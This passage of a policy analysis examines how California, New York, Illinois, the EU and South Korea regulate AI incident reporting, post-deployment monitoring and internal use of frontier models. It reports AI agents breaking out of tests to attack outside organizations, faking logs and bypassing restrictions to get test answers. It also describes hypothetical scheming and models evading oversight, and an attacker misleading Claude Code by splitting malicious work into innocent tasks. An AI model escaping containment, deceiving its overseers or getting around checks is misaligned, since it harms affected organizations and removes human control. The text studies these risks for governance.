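OpenAI's use of two models also weakens the argument about market access. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's later technical report, which gave the internal research model "the broadest confirmed role" in the incident, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had reporting duties for it, despite its smaller role. Andrš also argues that companies cannot assume the act exempts models they never release.

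This argument would not help if only an unreleased model were involved, which may become common if developers keep their best models for their own use. A drafter could avoid the problem by requiring reports about any model a company has trained and stating that a research exemption ends when a test affects outsiders.

OpenAI's handling of other incidents suggests that the definition of a serious incident leaves companies considerable discretion. OpenAI filed a report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that the agents had stolen nothing and that nobody had shown any measurable harm. It did not file one for another incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the AI Office knew of the incident and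 was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv added that the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

### Anthropic, Meta and other incidents

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either.

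These incidents may be a small fraction of the total. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites one account that put the number at frontier developers in the tens of thousands. Most were presumably minor, but with that many, requiring a separate report for every near miss may be impractical. A more practical law would require prompt reports when a model affects an outside organization and periodic totals for other incidents.

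When KQED covered the July attack, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers had not disclosed any comparable incidents. They may have had none, or had some and kept quiet. In late November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after a breakout.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for governments to make AI companies disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

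OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The July attack meets that definition. The word "could" also improves on current law, because officials would not have to wait for an injury.

Still, the proposal is narrow. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that another unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. An escape like that might not meet the proposal's definition, because a model could do it without bypassing anyone else's security. The definition would also exclude a model faking its logs without leaving OpenAI's network, and the theft of a model's weights.

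Extending SB 53 to models in training would also achieve little by itself, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident does not exclude unreleased models. In the state's view, the July attack fell outside that definition because of its conditions about injury, deception and catastrophic risk, so legislators would have to change those conditions.

Some people suspected OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the new requirements would cost smaller developers more and could protect OpenAI from competition (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI had itself warned Newsom that early-stage companies often cannot absorb the costs of regulation. But SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so few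 early-stage companies would face those costs. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI.

Calvin welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, which left little time to pass anything in 2026.

### State investigations

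California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. Other states acted without any frontier AI law. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how 15 states demanded information from the company. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, accusing OpenAI of a complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards.

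The Alabama subpoena relies only on the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern* describes it as a 17-page document with 16 requests. One request covers every incident in which an OpenAI model identified or used credentials on a public service, and another covers every unauthorized intrusion by an OpenAI model.

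An old consumer protection statute therefore let Alabama ask for far more information than California's AI law would have produced. But it is a poor substitute for a reporting duty, because officials could use it only after the companies had revealed the attack. Demanding the names of employees who raised safety concerns may also discourage their colleagues from putting such concerns in writing. Drafters who want candid records should protect those employees' identities.

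### California's order N-9-26

On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its preamble refers to AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat AI companies' security protocols. It also mentions a law he had signed earlier that month, which creates a system to certify independent organizations to review AI models for safety risks and sets standards for AI auditors.

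California Governor Newsom's order told state agencies to develop new AI safety rules and revived parts of SB 1047, including the "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations he released in November kept the kill switch as a state power to order a shutdown.

An emergency shutdown power would have been of limited use in July. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its own systems by the time the public heard about it, and no reporting duty would have alerted California officials sooner. The state would need much faster reports for such a power to work against an attack that lasts hours or days.

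*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that in early December, Newsom was planning another executive order to let agencies start preparing for new AI safety laws before the legislature passes them. The order could shorten the wait between a new statute and a working system, though Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

### The European Commission's planned investigations

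The Commission's enforcement powers took effect twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, and The Next Web reported that the unit responsible for using them had 36 people. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the summer's breaches, including whether they had affected organizations based in the EU.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, according to an account of Bloomberg's story in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

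Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The case would then focus on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, rather than on how it reported it. That would help the Commission, since OpenAI did notify the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack. But the companies can still invoke the research exemption, so the Commission will probably have to decide whether it covers a test that escapes containment. If the Commission fines either company, the EU courts may make the final decision.

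## Monitoring models after release

Laws on AI incidents have little effect if nobody notices the incidents. Problems become easier to miss after release, when millions of people use a model for purposes its developer may never have considered.

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence of how a released model behaves, how people use it and how it causes harm. An incident report covers a problem someone has already recognized, whereas monitoring is continuous and meant to find problems nobody has noticed yet. For example, a report might describe one victim of fraud, while monitoring might show that 2,000 accounts had requested the same kind of scam message in the same week.

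Biden's order required monitoring only of federal agencies' own AI. California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to monitor released models, but the EU's Code of Practice requires this of companies that have signed it.

### What testing before release misses

A model can respond differently to the same input, so testers may never see a rare failure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to keep measuring after release. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million responses. A developer that runs 10,000 test prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing one. If the released model then produces 100 million responses a day, about 100 of them will be dangerous.

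O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment Corrections* that some dangers also depend on conditions that a test lacks. Attackers invent new methods, the model interacts with other companies' software, and harms such as job losses in a critical industry take time to develop. A deceptive model might also recognize a test and behave well until it ends. Rao and colleagues report that researchers have already observed some models detecting evaluations.

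A released model can also become more capable. Users may connect it to a web browser, write software that lets it plan and carry out long tasks, or fine-tune it on new data. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send per hour. Agents built on the model, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, can now run without interruption. Start-ups sell these agents to the public, and someone soon uses them to destabilize a small country's government. The company changed only a usage limit, so even an excellent test of the original model could have missed the danger.

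Other misuse is visible only across many requests. One request to write a polite email from a bank looks harmless, but 50,000 similar requests from linked accounts probably mean fraud.

### Who holds the evidence

A developer rarely has all the data needed to judge a model's risk. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) traces the relevant information through the companies that develop a model, host it on their servers and build products with it. One company can do all three, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or different companies can. Microsoft has hosted a model made by the French company Mistral, and the language-learning company Duolingo has built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4.

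| What to monitor | Examples of data | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behavior | Answers, reasoning, use of tools | The company that runs the model |
| Its use | Number of users, industries, purposes | The host has totals; the application's developer knows more about purposes |
| Its effects on people | Fraud losses, medical errors, lost jobs | Users, hospitals, police, employers and statistical agencies |

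Stein and colleagues want governments to connect these kinds of data. A log can show that a model ranked job applicants, but not whether it rejected qualified people because of their names. A survey of applicants might detect the discrimination without identifying the model. Together, they could show that many employers used the same model and that its bias shut out the same people at each of them.

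Monitoring AI models after release has been compared with the work of the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines data on whole populations with reports from individual doctors and can then change a medicine's warning label or remove the medicine from the market. The comparison is useful, but harm from AI can be harder to trace. A doctor usually knows which drug a patient took, while someone harmed by an automated decision may not know that an AI model was involved.

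### Correcting or withdrawing a released model

Monitoring does little good if the developer cannot act on what it finds. O'Brien and colleagues call the available responses "deployment corrections" and sort them into five groups:

- restricting particular users, or allowing only approved ones
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing or restricting capabilities, for example by filtering outputs or disabling fine-tuning
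- prohibiting certain uses, such as those where a failure could kill someone
- shutting the model down

A developer can combine these measures. If criminals use a model to write malware, the developer might ban their accounts, filter code that resembles malware and keep the service running for everyone else. If it can't tell which users are dangerous, it might restrict access to customers it has already checked.

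O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to set thresholds in advance. In their example, a developer finds evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would call an emergency meeting, keep the model available only to customers who need it for safety, and move everyone else to an older model until the problem was fixed. Some responses have to be automatic, because a pathogen design must be blocked before the user receives it. Others need human judgment, and the developer should decide beforehand who has the authority to act. O'Brien and colleagues discuss one option from Toyota, where any worker could pull a cord to stop the production line.

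Developers find it harder to withdraw a model as more people come to depend on it. Microsoft removed its offensive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, a science model that made things up, after three days. Neither had many customers who relied on it. Shutting down a model that hospitals or emergency services use could cause deaths, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange a fallback with these customers, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

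The developer also loses money by withdrawing a model, and its customers may go to a less careful competitor. This is a good argument for a legal duty, because a company risks less by acting if its competitors must do the same. But CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept the kill switch from SB 1047, which was one of that bill's most controversial provisions. The European Commission can order a model's withdrawal, but an order works much better if the developer has already planned how to carry it out.

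### Choices for a drafter

Anyone drafting monitoring rules has no accepted standard to cite yet. Rao and colleagues wrote a report for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. But they mainly document problems, and practitioners told them it was often unclear what to monitor or what to do about an anomaly they had found.

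The law itself therefore has to specify some of the data. Stein and colleagues suggest starting with a few figures, including the number of users, usage by industry and region, the purpose of requests, and how much applications let a model use tools such as a web browser. These figures would help officials decide where to look, but they would not reveal a plot to make a weapon. For catastrophic risks, the law should also require developers to look for users seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks, repeat their capability tests, and record what they find and do.

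Rao and colleagues list the frequency of monitoring as an open question. Different kinds of monitoring probably need different schedules. Filters for dangerous output have to work in real time, while a monthly review could detect changes in who uses a model and why. A developer could repeat its main capability tests every six months, and sooner if it gives the model new tools, loosens a usage limit or learns of a technique that makes the model much more capable. Tests at fixed dates alone would miss sudden changes, but they are still needed because a company that tested only in response to changes could avoid testing by not looking for them.

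Developers have an interest in concluding that their own models are safe, so outside researchers should be able to check. These researchers may need more access than an ordinary account provides. Rao and colleagues describe an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Participants in the workshops also complained that outside evaluations were often one-off. A law could give approved researchers continuing access, protect them from being sued for good-faith testing, and require the developer to respond to serious findings.

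Openly released models are the hardest case, because the developer cannot see most of their use or withdraw the copies. O'Brien and colleagues expressly exclude such models from their proposals. A developer can also lose control of a model through a leak. In another of their scenarios, someone leaks one company's weights, and users of the leaked model develop attacks that defeat a second company's filters, so the second company has to take its model off the market.

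Some monitoring of open models is still possible after release. Stein and colleagues note that when a cloud company hosts an open model, it receives and processes the usage data, so a drafter could place duties on large hosts. Those duties wouldn't cover people who run the model on their own machines. The developer can also retest its own copy when new techniques appear and follow public forums where people discuss what they have done with the model. Since the developer can't correct a model it has published, the law should require more of it before release, including tests with the safeguards removed and with any modifications that outsiders could make cheaply.

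### Privacy and cost

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers' secrets, so requiring companies to monitor models after release could lead to surveillance of users. Removing names is not enough to protect users' privacy, because the time and details of their activity can still identify them. Companies may also need consent to share logs legally, or may have promised business customers not to share them.

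Developers can reduce this problem by using software that groups conversations and reports only general patterns, roughly as Anthropic's tool Clio does. Clio's developers, cited by Rao and colleagues, describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, because investigators can learn less from broader groups. Stein and colleagues also suggest studying conversations that users have agreed to donate, though criminals are unlikely to donate theirs.

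Officials can use grouped data to learn how many people use a model for medical advice, which avoids most of the privacy concern. Finding a single user who is trying to make a toxin raises a greater concern, because someone will probably have to read that user's conversation. A law should limit who can read flagged conversations, set a deadline for deleting them and prohibit their use for unrelated purposes such as advertising. Officials would normally need only totals and descriptions of serious cases.

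Participants in NIST's workshops often complained about the cost of monitoring, especially when people have to review a model's output or an AI agent works on a task for hours. Too many false alarms can also exhaust reviewers until they miss the real ones. Some researchers expect developers to accept a "monitorability tax", for example by releasing a slightly less capable model because its reasoning is easier to follow.

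These costs are a poor reason to exempt a developer with more than $500 million in revenue. By 2023, OpenAI's policies described automatic flagging and human review of possible abuse, so a legal duty would partly require what large companies already do. The costs are a stronger objection for small companies that build applications on someone else's model. Governments could survey a sample of these companies instead of asking all of them for continuous data. The US Census Bureau already surveys businesses about their use of AI.

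### The state laws require a framework, not monitoring

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 lists ten topics that a large frontier developer must address in its frontier AI framework, but none of them is monitoring models after release. New York and Illinois use nearly the same list.

The closest requirement to monitoring is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A company needs some monitoring to identify incidents, but the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that the company could monitor for very little. Detecting only deaths, injuries and serious deception by the model might be enough to comply, even if the company missed a steady rise in requests for help with hacking.

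Developers must also review the framework at least once a year and describe what would make them update it. This review covers only the document, so a company could reread its procedures, decide they were still suitable and change nothing, without collecting new evidence about its models.

A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and its framework explains how it decides which versions qualify. In the scenario about the usage limit, the company had not modified the model, so it could reasonably conclude that it did not need to publish a new report. Each report must also give people a way to contact the developer. Their messages could be a good source of warnings, but the laws do not require anyone to answer them or look for patterns in them.

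A voluntary promise can become binding, because all three states penalize large developers that break their own frameworks. If a framework promises monthly checks for biological misuse and the company skips them, the Attorney General could sue. In Illinois, the annual auditor should also notice the missed checks. The penalties give companies a reason to promise less. Companies can also weaken a promise later, as long as they publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

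The first of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. There are currently few of these on monitoring to incorporate. If NIST eventually publishes a monitoring standard, developers will have to consider it but may not have to adopt it.

New York's legislators seem to have expected incident reports to provide much of the monitoring after release. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) includes a finding that incident reporting systems help people understand and monitor AI's effects after deployment. But the act requires reports of only a few extreme events, which makes this finding less convincing.

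New York's regulator could fill part of this gap with its rulemaking power, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as broad. A rule requiring developers to report misuse figures every quarter would probably be easier to defend in court than one specifying how they must monitor their models, because the act is mainly about transparency.

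### Monitoring duties in the EU and South Korea

The Code of Practice requires signatories to gather information about a model's capabilities, behavior and effects after release, and to use it to judge whether the risk is still acceptable. Signatories that build their own products with the model must also monitor it there. The Code suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-protecting analysis of logs.

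Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, with some exceptions for models no riskier than one already shown to be safe. They must update their report to the AI Office if they have reason to think its safety case no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or people are using it differently. They must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

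The Code's requirement is much closer to a real monitoring duty than anything in the state laws. In the scenario about the usage limit, a signatory would have had to look for the new agents and reconsider its risk assessment. But the Code largely lets the company choose its methods, and what counts as "appropriate" monitoring is open to argument. A company that has not signed must show the AI Office in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

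South Korea's statute itself requires developers to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Because the monitoring duty refers to incidents, a developer could argue that it need not study gradual changes in how people use a model. The small maximum fine gives developers little reason to interpret the duty more broadly.

### What companies find on their own

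Some developers publish accounts of the misuse they detect. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had split the work into tasks that looked innocent and told the model they were testing a client's defenses. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned affected organizations and contacted the authorities.

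No test before release could have identified this group, and a filter that judged each request separately might have missed the attack. The case is good evidence that monitoring sometimes works. But Anthropic decided what to investigate and what to publish, and it did not name the victims. Readers also cannot tell from one success how many similar attacks the company missed, or whether the same group was using a competitor's model.

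Clio has similar limits. According to Rao and colleagues, its developers acknowledge that they cannot be certain what a user intends, that their findings may not apply to other companies' models, and that conversations do not directly show AI's effects on society. A user who asks how a virus spreads might be a student or a terrorist, and the conversation may end before it becomes clear which.

Companies also publish little about how they enforce their own rules, including whether they explain a ban or allow an appeal. Reports of striking cases don't provide this information. A law could require every large developer to publish the same figures twice a year: how many accounts it flagged and banned for each kind of dangerous use, how many of those decisions it reversed, and how long it took to act. Outsiders would also need to know total usage, because 500 banned accounts could mean careful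 enforcement at a small service or almost none at a large one.

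## Rules for models used inside the company that built them

Most legal duties still begin when a model is released. Developers are usually the first users of their own strongest models, and they sometimes run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Monitoring after release comes too late for a model that its developer has already been using for months.

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and to send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. None of the three sets a standard for internal use or requires permission for it. Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers a model that a company never puts on the market.

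### Why rules begin at release

Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, published one of the first detailed reports on the subject, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The report defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organization that developed it.

The focus on release comes from ordinary product safety. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares it to crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices, where the main danger is to the customer. Release is also when users, researchers, journalists and competitors can start examining a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that an internal model gets no such scrutiny, so regulators depend on what the company discloses.

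A company can use a model internally for months before the public gets access. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff began using a version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, and the public still had no access four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the blog AI Futures Notes.

Staff may also have a more dangerous version of a model than customers do. Companies often keep "helpful-only" models for research, trained to comply with any request. Kwon and Casper add that an internal model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models in the July 2026 intrusion were running with reduced safeguards.

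Stix and colleagues admitted they had no public evidence of how much access internal models have. Companies' statements suggest it is considerable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code and that Claude was playing a very active role in designing the next Claude.

Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work alone for long periods. Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) reports that the model's work included mathematics that led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Staff then found failures that earlier tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. The company built new tests from those failures, improved its monitoring and restored limited access.

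This is a good reason not to ban internal use, since it is better for a few hundred employees to discover a failure than for millions of customers to. But the model had already passed the tests OpenAI gave it, so a law that required only a test before internal use would not have revealed the problem either.

### The risks that Apollo and METR describe

Testing a model shortly before release does not stop someone from stealing it earlier. METR notes that a company can end misuse by switching a model off, but the risk of theft remains as long as the weights exist.

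**Loss of control.** Stix and colleagues worry most about "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose a company tells a model to improve the company's AI research. The model cuts training costs by two-thirds, so staff give it more computing power and less supervision. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down, and it finds ways around them. If the company rewards the results without noticing the shortcuts, the model will take more of them, and it may pass this behavior on to the successors it helps build.

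The scenario is hypothetical and relies partly on "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that systems with very different goals will tend to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because both help achieve almost any goal. When Stix and colleagues wrote, the evidence for scheming came from controlled experiments, in which models often schemed incompetently. The July intrusion makes part of the scenario more plausible, because OpenAI's models broke through restrictions to get the answers to a test, but it does not show that they had lasting goals of their own.

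AI that improves AI could speed up progress without the public noticing. In an illustrative calculation, Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, meaning that a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the computing. If AI systems doing the research raised this to nine times a year, the company would make a normal year's progress in half a year, because two threefold gains multiply to nine.

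A ninefold gain in one year would double the rate of progress, because the same gain normally takes two years. They describe this as a tripling, but that would mean a 27-fold gain each year, or a normal year's progress every four months. Either way, the company might need no new data centers, so outsiders who track hardware could miss the change. The company would also have less time to test each model before using the next one.

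**Concentration of power.** Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with sole access to a much stronger model. They could use it for political manipulation or cyberattacks, and eventually to seize power, without the many accomplices that a coup normally needs. This is the most speculative of the four risks, since it requires a lead so large that neither competitors nor governments could respond with models of their own. METR argues, more modestly, that any employee with access might misuse a powerful model, and that testing it after staff have started using it cannot prevent that.

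A law that only delays release could make some of these risks worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that if a company holds back a model but keeps using it to build better ones, the gap grows between the models the company has and those everyone else can study or use. The post lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that might have this effect. It suggests that companies should release models capable of automating AI research before using them for that research.

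The post acknowledges that early release also helps criminals, and that competitors could use the model to speed up their own research. Its criticism of SB 53 seems overstated, because writing a transparency report should not delay a release for long. The criticism is much stronger against a law that makes companies wait for approval to release a model but lets them use it freely inside the company while they wait. A law that requires a safety test before release should normally require the same test before extensive internal use.

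### What they propose

METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before many employees start using a model, and to forecast those capabilities before training it. It also calls for monitoring of internal use, published policies on how companies handle the risks, and much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

The proposals in *AI Behind Closed Doors* are more detailed, though they are addressed to companies rather than legislators. Stix and colleagues recommend five measures:

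- tests for scheming before internal use, with safeguards that depend on the results
- a policy on which employees, and which AI systems, may use a model and for what
- a team that runs the tests, and a separate board that decides whether to allow internal use
- disclosure of the model's abilities and test results to selected staff and government agencies
- emergency plans drawn up with governments

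The board could consist of outside experts or, for the most capable models, government officials. A board of outside experts would have only as much power as the company allowed. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote that cites what happened to OpenAI's previous board.

### What a drafter has to decide

A law on internal deployment first needs to define the term without relying on the company's own labels. A model that writes code for its successor is both a research project and a working tool, so a company could call it research indefinitely.

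Kwon and Casper describe two ways to decide which internal models a law should cover. The first is based on what the model does, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. This targets the risk well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. The second is to cover any model that takes more than a set amount of total computing to run. That is easier to verify, but it could cover a harmless model that summarizes documents all day and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

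The two would work better together. The duty could begin once internal use passes a set amount of computing, or earlier if the model can start training runs, change security-critical code or act without its usual safeguards. The number of users would be a poor measure, because ten researchers using a model to run AI experiments deserve more attention than 3,000 employees using one to write emails.

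Lawmakers must next choose between requiring disclosure, assessment or approval. Disclosure takes the least work, but officials must then rely on the company's account. Requiring an assessment makes the company look for problems, though the results can quickly go out of date. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single change seemed important. A law should therefore require a new assessment when changes add up to a significant difference, or when the company gives the model a new kind of work.

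Requiring approval would let officials refuse it. American law already requires approval for some dangerous products before they go on sale. A manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and must state the maximum quantity and the number of people who may be exposed. Testing a new pesticide can require an experimental use permit. Stix and colleagues drew on these examples in proposing limits on access, but did not propose a permit for AI.

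Requiring a permit for every internal model would be hard to administer, because the models change constantly and few officials could judge the applications. Permits make more sense for a small number of uses, such as letting a model direct AI research with little human supervision.

A badly written reporting duty can also discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only the risk assessments it carries out, and the law sets no minimum for them, the company has a reason to do them badly or skip them. Biden's order had the same weakness. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements, and would let companies combine and anonymize some reports so that nobody suffers for finding a problem.

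Arnold and Llerena also favor reports at fixed intervals, partly because a deadline tied to release encourages companies to rush. Some outside testers already get days instead of weeks to examine a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

One penalty Kwon and Casper list is to bar a company from releasing models until it follows the rules on internal use. This would press the company to comply, but it could widen the gap between internal and public models unless the law also restricted internal use during the ban. Their other options, fines that rise with revenue and personal liability for executives who lie about internal models, avoid this problem.

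### What the state laws require

The three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers must publish a transparency report only when they release a model. Two items in the frontier AI framework deal with internal use. A large frontier developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

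None of the laws defines "extensively". A company could claim that a model used by one team for six months had not been used extensively, even if the team was using it to build the next frontier model. New York's AI office could clarify the term through its rulemaking power. In California, the developer's own framework will probably determine what the term means unless a court does.

As with monitoring, a company must keep any promise about internal use that it puts in its framework, but it chooses what to promise. Gluck notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act explicitly requires any specific test.

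Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send it every three months to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the state's AI office in New York. Illinois allows another reasonable schedule if its emergency agency agrees, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The article gives no later starting date for the Illinois summaries, so they appear to be due from January 2027, a year before developers there must publish a framework explaining how they make the assessments.

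Because the rule requires a summary of "any assessment," a company that made none in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarize. Skipping assessments altogether would probably breach the company's framework, but doing fewer or shallower ones might not. Replacing "any assessment" with "an assessment, conducted at least every three months" would close this gap.

Officials also receive only the summary, without the test results behind it. California and New York have no independent check on whether the summary is accurate. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check compliance with the act's framework requirements and could find that a company skipped an assessment it had promised.

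Employees may therefore be the only people who know that a summary is misleading. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers and require large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously and to update those employees every month. But the protection applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices a model behaving strangely might not qualify. New York's law has no whistleblower protection.

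The revenue test is a particular problem for rules on internal use, because a company that sells nothing may keep all its models in-house. Safe Superintelligence, which says it aims to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, might earn too little to have to send the state any summaries until it has built one.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But it prohibits only deployment that breaks the rules, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that this prohibition would have no effect on a company that kept its model to itself. Officials also might not know to ask such a company for its code, data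 and weights.

### Who may see the summaries

The summaries are confidential. Gluck's comparison suggests in one place that developers must publish them in their transparency reports, but under the provision it quotes, developers send them only to the state. The Illinois act exempts specified information from public records requests, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*.

New York's AI office may pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, but California's sharing clause, as Gluck describes it, mentions only incident reports. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because a summary might describe an unexpected advance in automated research, or deception that does not count as a critical safety incident. They argue that the federal government would usually be the right body to handle either, and that the information is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in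 Illinois".

The summaries should still be kept confidential, since a description of a powerful unreleased model would help a thief decide what to steal. A law could let state officials share the summaries with named federal agencies that have secure facilities, and require them to share any summary that describes a serious threat to national security.

### Does the EU AI Act cover a model that never reaches the market?

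The EU AI Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which is a usable product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. A system comes under the act if its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. The duties concerning systemic risk apply to models, and for general-purpose models the act refers only to placing on the market. On a narrow reading, a company could use a very dangerous model internally without having any of those duties, as long as it had not placed the model on the market.

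Stix and colleagues read "putting into service" as covering models as well as systems. Kwon and Casper argue more carefully for a similar conclusion, drawing on a 2025 paper by Matteo Pistillo. Under Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory introduction, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company can do little with a model until it adds tools, permissions and connections to other software. On this view, most models used for real work inside a company are part of a system, and the act covers them.

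This argument has weaknesses. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights are not affected. A model that organizes the company's meeting notes would be exempt, but one that writes most of the code for its next chatbot probably would not. The company could still argue that the second model is not essential, because it was already selling a chatbot without that model's help.

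The definition refers to own use in the EU, so a developer could restrict an unreleased model to its American staff and argue that it had put nothing into service in Europe.

The research exemptions may protect companies less than they hope. One covers AI developed solely for scientific research, and Kwon and Casper argue that using a model to speed up commercial development does not qualify. The other, which is central to the dispute over the July intrusion, covers research and testing before release. Kwon and Casper think this exemption ends once a company starts using the system for internal work.

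Even if the act applies, the AI Office would learn relatively little about an internal model. Signatories of the Code of Practice must assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, but they don't have to send the AI Office a detailed report on a model until they place it on the market. Before that, the office mainly receives the company's safety framework, which describes its general procedures.

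The EU could settle most of this by extending the duties to any provider that sells AI in Europe and uses a model above the compute threshold for its own work, wherever its staff are.

| Law or bill | Duty before internal use | Information for officials | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Follow the company's own framework before "extensive" use | Summary every three months | None |
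| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same, from 2028 | Summary every three months or on an agreed schedule | Annual audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risk, if the act applies | General framework and serious incidents | AI Office |
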